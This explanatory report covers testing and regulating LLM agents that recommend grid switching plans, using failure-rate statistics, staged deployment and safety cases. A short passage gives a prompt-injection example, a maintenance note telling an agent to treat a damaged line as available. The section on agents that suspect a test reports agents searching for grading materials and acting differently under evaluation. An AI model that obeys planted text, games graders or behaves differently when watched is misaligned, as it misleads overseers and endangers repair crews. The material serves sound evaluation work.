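| Compared with | Fixed-time signals, MaxPressure and other controllers | Manual control |
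| Duration | Five records of one hour each | Six weeks, evening peaks on weekdays |
| Main result | Travel time about 36% lower than fixed-time signals and 4% lower than MaxPressure | Average queue 9.3% shorter than with manual control |

The roads, the measure, the point of comparison and the model's task all changed between the simulator and the street, so the two results aren't a matched pair and subtracting 9.3% from 36% wouldn't give a sim-to-real gap.

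The difference in measures is the easiest to account for, because queue length can be converted to waiting time. By Little's law, when traffic is steady, the average number of vehicles in a queue equals their arrival rate times their average wait. If 10 cars arrive each minute and each waits 3 minutes, an average of 30 are waiting. With the same traffic, a 9.3% shorter queue therefore means roughly 9.3% less waiting. In the simulator, waiting time was about 44% lower than with fixed-time signals and 21% lower than with MaxPressure.

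The live improvement looks smaller, but that may be because human operators are harder to beat than a fixed cycle, because a plan based on yesterday's forecast can't respond to today's traffic, or because real streets are less orderly than simulated ones. For example, the real intersections are 600 to 800 metres apart, while those in the training network were 300 metres apart. The published results aren't enough to tell which explanations are right. It is also unclear whether the city needed a language model, because nobody tested MaxPressure on the same streets, and it might have shortened the queues by just as much.

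Zou and colleagues could probably create a true pair from data like those they already have. They would build the ten intersections in their simulator, feed in the traffic recorded during the six weeks, and run the same plans the city used. If the simulator showed queues 15% shorter than under manual control, the gap would be 15 − 9.3, or 5.7 points. Adding MaxPressure to the simulation would show whether that simple rule was worth a live trial.

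*VLMLight* uses a language model to decide whether a conventional reinforcement-learning program should handle the traffic or whether the situation calls for slower, step-by-step reasoning. In experiments, this reduced emergency vehicles' waiting times by up to 65% compared with reinforcement learning alone, while ordinary traffic did less than 1% worse. A city could introduce such a system gradually by leaving routine traffic to the program it already trusts and recording what the language model would have done in emergencies. But emergencies are rare at any one intersection, so the city would need many intersections or a long trial to learn how often the model is wrong.

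## How much evidence an infrastructure decision needs

How long a trial must last depends on the acceptable error rate for the agent. The main official documents on AI in infrastructure leave that rate for the companies that build or use the systems to decide.

### What the authorities ask for

The most practical guidance is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with eight partner agencies in the US and six other countries. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment, such as the controllers that open and close circuit breakers. The guidance is voluntary and meant for owners and operators of critical infrastructure.

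CISA advises operators to test an AI system first on equipment built for testing, then on more realistic systems with real hardware connected, and only then in production. It also advises them to keep people involved in critical decisions and to return to ordinary automation if the AI's output falls below their thresholds for performance and safety. CISA says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can be unreliable and make up plausible facts.

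It's less clear whether this excludes an agent that recommends a switching plan (an ordered list of breakers to open and close) to an operator who makes the decision. CISA lists recommendations to operators as one use of AI, but adds that language models typically run on business networks, possibly with data exported from the equipment.

CISA gives a fictional example of how a company should set its targets. The company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and aims to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. Its only requirement for errors is that false alarms be "rare". The example identifies premature replacement as the risk, but doesn't mention that a generator could break down after the AI has judged it healthy.

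The EU's AI Act is binding and covers AI used as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Both the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it, have duties. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment from July, delayed the start of these duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. For most systems already in use by then, the duties apply only if the design changes significantly afterwards. A utility that replaces its agent's model every few months could well meet that condition.

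Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 9*, providers must test a high-risk system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose, and the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". Providers must therefore set a threshold before testing, but the article doesn't specify what it should be. The choice of metric matters as much as the threshold, because an agent could meet a threshold of 99% correct plans even if every plan in the other 1% endangered a repair crew.

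The EU AI Act probably covers an agent that recommends switching on a power grid. Draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* count a system as high-risk if it detects grid anomalies to support decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdown. They exclude a system that warns of an outage so that an operator can switch loads, partly because a false warning doesn't itself cause an outage. A bad switching plan can cause one if the operator approves it, so the agent seems closer to the first example. The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May (Agence Europe, *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026), seven weeks before the EU adopted a new definition of "safety component".

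The Act also exempts some systems that don't materially influence a decision, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*. A program that corrects the formatting of a finished switching plan might qualify, but an agent that writes the plan would have difficulty qualifying because its purpose is to influence the decision.

NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, has published a white paper on AI in real-time operations, which the American Public Power Association summarizes, but a white paper can't impose duties. NERC's newer guideline on large loads is also non-binding. NERC plans to file binding requirements by the end of 2026, according to Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline*, but these concern sites that draw a lot of power, such as data centres, not AI that advises grid operators. CISA also refers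 operators to the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute. That framework is voluntary and lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate.

| Document | Binding? | Whom it covers | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA guidance | No | Owners and operators of critical infrastructure | Operators choose their own thresholds |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Yes, from December 2027 for infrastructure | Providers and deployers in the EU | Thresholds required, but no number given |
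| NERC white paper on AI | No | Grid operators in North America | No binding limit |
| NIST framework | No | Any organisation | Each organisation sets its own tolerance |

### How much a clean record shows

A utility that has to choose its own limit also has to know how many tests would show that an agent meets it. Suppose an agent fails with probability *p* on each run, independently of the other runs. The chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

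upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. The table applies the formula to several tests from earlier sections.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | One success at each operating point of the 39-bus grid |
| 10 | 26% | GPT-5.5 on the short-circuit task |
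| 41 | 7.0% | A perfect score on the power-engineering tasks |
| 46 | 6.3% | The best agents at restoring cases on the 89-bus grid |
| 120 | 2.5% | Prescribed studies on the 10,000-bus grid |
| 300 | 1.0% | |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | |

The 7% bound applies to the average failure rate across the 41 power-engineering tasks. Those tasks are all of different kinds, so an agent could still fail most of the time on one kind. The 120 prescribed studies were divided among four models. If each model ran 30, the bound for any one model rises to 9.5%.

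Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the total needed rises to about 4,740, and if two fail, to about 6,300. An agent has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, it will complete 3,000 runs without a failure only 5% of the time. At 1 in 10,000, it will do so 74% of the time.

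A simulator can supply thousands of runs. If one call to a language model takes 25 seconds, in line with the grid-planning tests by Konjicija and Peleš, and each run needs 20 calls, 3,000 runs take about 17 days one after another, or less than a day on 20 computers. A control room that needs one switching plan a day would take more than eight years to collect 3,000 runs in live operation.

### Why the real failure rate may be higher

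The bound holds only for a fresh test. Suppose an agent fails one of 3,000 cases, and its developers fix the fault and rerun the same cases. A clean result then shows mainly that the agent can handle those cases. The developers need new hidden cases to support a claim about other cases, which is one reason to have a private generator like the one for the power-engineering tasks.

The bound also applies only to the version that the testers ran. A new model, a rewritten prompt or an updated solver can introduce a failure that the old version never had. If a control room needs ten plans a day and the supplier replaces the model every three months, each version gets about 900 live trials, enough for a bound of 0.33%. Earlier versions' records are still useful, but a utility can't simply add their runs to the new version's total. A utility should at least have the supplier keep the version fixed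 until the utility has repeated its simulator tests on the new one.

Related test cases count for less than independent ones. Suppose testers make 3,000 cases by taking 30 grid states and varying the loads in each 100 times. An agent that misreads one of the 30 states may fail all 100 of its variations. A standard approximation from survey statistics gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative:

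effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where *m* is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With *m* = 100 and a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 cases are worth about 275, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. If every group passes or fails as a whole, they are worth 30.

A low overall failure rate can hide failures in emergencies. If one request in 1,000 concerns an emergency, an agent that handles every ordinary request correctly and fails in every emergency has an overall failure rate of 1 in 1,000. It would still complete 3,000 randomly chosen requests without a failure about 5% of the time, because the sample would include no emergencies. Testers therefore need a separate sample of emergencies, with 300 runs and no failures to bound the failure rate in emergencies at 1%. Few utilities have records of 300 comparable emergencies,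 so most cases will have to come from a simulator. Emergencies are also where a simulator's physics is hardest to trust, as the DC power-flow model showed.

A lenient evaluator weakens the bound too. If it misses half of the dangerous plans, 3,000 apparently clean runs support a bound of 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

This arithmetic doesn't cover an attacker, who can look for an input that makes the agent fail and use it repeatedly. CISA warns of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads. For example, an attacker might add a sentence to a maintenance note telling the agent to treat a damaged line as available. Random test cases would almost never include such a note, so the utility needs testers who deliberately try to mislead the agent.

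### An agent that suspects a test

An agent may behave differently if it recognises a test. A grid simulator contains many clues, such as a well-known 39-bus network, loads in round numbers or a tool with "simulate" in its name. In the InfraBench tests of server repairs, a few agents searched for the grading materials, so they had evidently considered that their work would be graded.

If an agent behaves differently when it suspects a test, the results will be biased in a way that more runs can't correct. Suppose it checks every plan twice when it suspects a test and only once in ordinary work. Three thousand clean simulator runs would then give an accurate bound on the failure rate only for the more careful behaviour. It may be more dangerous for an agent to mistake a live grid for a simulator, because it might try a risky step to see what happens.

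Testers can check whether an agent behaves differently when a case looks like a test by presenting the same 500 cases in two forms, one with generic names and round numbers and the other resembling a request from the utility's own control room. If the agent runs noticeably more checks or makes fewer dangerous proposals in one form, its simulator score is a poor guide to its behaviour in use. Finding no difference would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the agent might respond to a clue that the testers hadn't thought of. The agent might also write in its reasoning that a case looks like a test, but it could treat the case as one without writing this down.

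Using live data removes many of the clues that an agent is being tested, but an agent that remembers earlier requests could still notice that the grid never changes in response to its proposals. A utility therefore shouldn't rely only on the agent behaving as it did in tests. It also needs limits that work regardless of what the agent believes, such as separate software that checks every plan.

### Six stages for an agent that recommends switching

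When a crew needs to repair a power line, an operator has to disconnect it without overloading the remaining lines. Suppose a utility wants an agent to recommend the switching plans. A plan is dangerous if it would overload equipment, black out customers, or put voltage on equipment that people are working on.

Each stage in the table gives the agent more contact with the real grid. Before each stage begins, the utility should write down which results would stop the agent, because failures are easy to explain away afterwards.

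| Stage | What it adds | Result that should stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden simulator cases | Thousands of runs, including emergencies | It exceeds the failure limit, or a simple script does as well |
| Replay of past events | Real data, with missing measurements and outdated records | It does much worse than in the simulator on the same measure |
| Equipment in the loop | Delays, refused commands and breakers that stick | It continues after a step that didn't take effect |
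| Shadow operation | The real mixture of requests | It proposes a dangerous plan that the separate check passes |
| Advice with approval | Operators' reactions to the advice | Operators approve too many flawed plans |
| Limited action with rollback | Consequences of the agent's own actions | It attempts a forbidden action, or a rollback fails |

The simulator should use full AC power flow with voltage, reactive-power and line limits. Some test tasks should have no safe plan, so that the correct answer is to say so. Testers should also compare the agent with a script, because a simple loading rule found more of the dangerous double outages than GPT-5.5 did. If a script does as well as the agent, the utility should use the script because its behaviour is easier to predict.

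In a replay test, the agent gets the data from past switching requests, restricted to what the operator knew at the time. If it succeeds on 99% of simulator cases but only 90% of 200 past requests, the gap is 9 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 13. The testers should find the cause before going on. When the agent's plan differs from the one operators used, the records can't show how the grid would have responded, so testers still have to check the plan in a simulator. Replay is a better test of how the agent handles real data than of whether the simulator's physics is right.

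In an equipment-in-the-loop test, a computer simulates the grid in real time while real relays and control-room software respond to it. A breaker might show as open although one of its three contacts has stuck closed. A good agent would notice that current is still flowing and advise the operator to stop. A test with stored data can't show whether an agent would do this, because the data don't react.

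In **shadow operation**, the agent runs on live data, and the utility records its proposals without carrying them out. CISA recommends sending data out of the equipment network without giving the AI system lasting access to that network. This suits shadow operation because the agent only needs to read data. Operators shouldn't see a proposal until they have made their own plan, because otherwise the agent may influence the plan it is compared with.

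At ten plans a day, six months of shadow operation produces about 1,800 proposals. If none is dangerous, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous plans is 0.17%. Judging them all at 15 minutes each would take 450 hours. Software could instead check every proposal for overloads and voltage problems while engineers examine a random 200, without knowing which plans came from the agent. If those 200 are clean, the bound rises to 1.5% for mistakes that only an engineer would notice. Meta's figures on wrong hypotheses shared by engineers and an agent suggest that agreement with the operator isn't enough to show that a plan is safe.

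Shadow operation is also the first stage that can produce real-use results to compare with the simulator's, using the same agent, task and measure. It still can't show how operators will react to the agent's advice.

When an agent's advice requires approval, the operator sees each proposal and decides whether to use it. The utility can test how well operators catch mistakes by inserting flawed plans into exercises on a training simulator. If operators approve six of 60 flawed plans, they miss 10%. They will probably miss more in real work, because people tend to become less alert when errors are rare, and a flawed plan might appear once in 500 proposals instead of once in ten, as in the exercises.

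CISA also warns that people who depend on AI can lose the skills they need when it fails. New York's regulators raised a similar concern about "growing dependency" when they asked utilities to list their AI systems, according to Utility Dive. Operators could write their own plans one day a week to stay in practice and to check whether the agent still saves time.

**Limited action.** The agent can now carry out a few actions by itself, starting with those that do little harm if they are wrong. An example is switching a capacitor bank, which raises the local voltage, when the grid is lightly loaded. Software that the agent can't change should enforce the list of permitted actions and the number allowed per day. Microsoft's network agents already have this kind of authority or more, but a cloud provider can usually send traffic around a device an agent has wrongly switched off.

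People should remain responsible for isolating a line for a repair crew, however good the agent's earlier results are, because a rollback can't undo an electric shock to a worker. The same conclusion follows from CISA's advice against leaving safety decisions to language models. Rollback can also fail when nobody is in danger. Reclosing a breaker may not restore a grid whose voltage has already collapsed, just as a rollback failed during Meta's routing outage.

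*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar ladder for agents that run networks and cloud services. For each level of authority, it specifies which tools an agent may use to read data, which it may use to make changes, and which checks it can't bypass. The survey draws on 185 sources and finds fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults. The evidence is much less complete for agents that change configurations or act by themselves, although those agents can do the most damage.

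### The case for asking for less

A utility could demand so much evidence that no agent ever qualified. People make mistakes too, so an agent's failure rate should be compared with a human baseline, as in METR's study of software changes. If operators wrote a dangerous plan 1 time in 1,000 and an agent 1 time in 2,000, a limit of 1 in 50,000 would exclude the agent and leave planning to the operators, who make dangerous plans twice as often.

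The comparison is fair in principle but hard to make. At these error rates, operators would produce about two dangerous plans in 1,800 and the agent about one, too few to show which is safer. A utility can compare smaller, more frequent mistakes, such as unnecessary steps, but these may not predict the dangerous ones.

An AI agent can pose more risk than human operators even if its error rate is the same. Operators tend to make different mistakes on different days, but if 50 control rooms use the same model, one bad update could give all of them the same flawed advice during the same storm. The agent may therefore need a lower error rate than a person, or the control rooms may need to install updates at different times.

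Delay also has a downside, because an agent that finds safe plans faster could shorten repairs and leave the grid with fewer lines out of service. A utility that waited eight years for 3,000 live plans would lose those benefits, and its evidence would be about a model no longer in use. Each additional run also lowers the bound by less. The first 300 clean runs bring it down to 1%, the next 2,700 lower it by 0.9 percentage points, and another 27,000 by only 0.09 points.

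The strongest reason to ask for less is that the agent doesn't have to be safe by itself. Suppose a utility carries out 5,000 switching plans a year and will accept one dangerous plan in ten years, or 1 in 50,000. Testing the agent alone to this standard would take about 150,000 clean runs. Now suppose separate software checks each plan and catches 99% of the dangerous ones. The agent then needs a failure rate below only 1 in 500, which takes about 1,500 clean runs. To show that the check misses no more than 1%, testers can give it about 300 dangerous plans, all of which it must catch. The total falls from 150,000 tests to about 1,800. (Since each bound can be wrong 5% of the time, the combined confidence is at least 90% instead of 95%.)

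The saving depends on the check being independent of the agent. If the agent and the checking software both read the same network records, a line missing from the records is missing for both. If such an error makes one plan in 10,000 dangerous, the utility would carry out a dangerous plan about once every two years, however well the agent and the check did in their separate tests. A better check would compare the records with live measurements before the study begins. The 300 dangerous plans should also include mistakes the agent really makes, since software that catches every overload may miss a wrong breaker number.

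False alarms limit how strict the check can be. At a failure rate of 1 in 500, the agent would write about ten dangerous plans a year. If the check also rejects 2% of the good ones, it will raise about 100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eleven will be real. CISA advises operators to compare false and true alarms in this way, because frequent false ones distract people and lead to further mistakes. An operator who has correctly overridden ten alarms in a row may well override the next one even if it is real.

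The amount of evidence should therefore depend on what could happen if the agent is wrong and how likely something else is to stop the mistake. A tool that flags missing data in an application might need a few hundred test cases, as long as engineers still check the entries that matter. An agent whose plans go to both a sound independent check and an attentive operator needs much more testing, but far less than 150,000 runs. No realistic number of simulator runs would be enough for an agent that could energise a line while people are working on it.

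### Making a safety case

Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore platforms often have to present a safety case, a written argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. For the switching agent, the main claim might be that using it for planned line repairs at one control centre will lead to no more than one dangerous plan in ten years. The utility would divide this into smaller claims and give the evidence for each:

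- The agent proposes a dangerous plan less than once in 500, according to hidden simulator cases and shadow operation.
- The check catches at least 99% of dangerous plans, according to tests with known mistakes.
- The agent and the check rarely fail together, according to tests with deliberately corrupted network records.
- Operators can still write plans without the agent, according to regular practice.

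The third claim would probably have the weakest support, because testers can only corrupt the records in ways they have thought of. Setting out the argument this way shows a reviewer that more simulator runs wouldn't help much and that the utility should work on the records instead. A benchmark score can support the first claim but provides almost no evidence for the other three.

The utility also has to state in the safety case when the case stops being valid. A new model would require re-examining the first claim and possibly the third, but the second only if the new model makes kinds of mistakes that the check has never been tested against. A change to the network would affect more of the argument. After either change, the utility could repeat only the relevant tests and keep the agent in shadow operation until they were finished.
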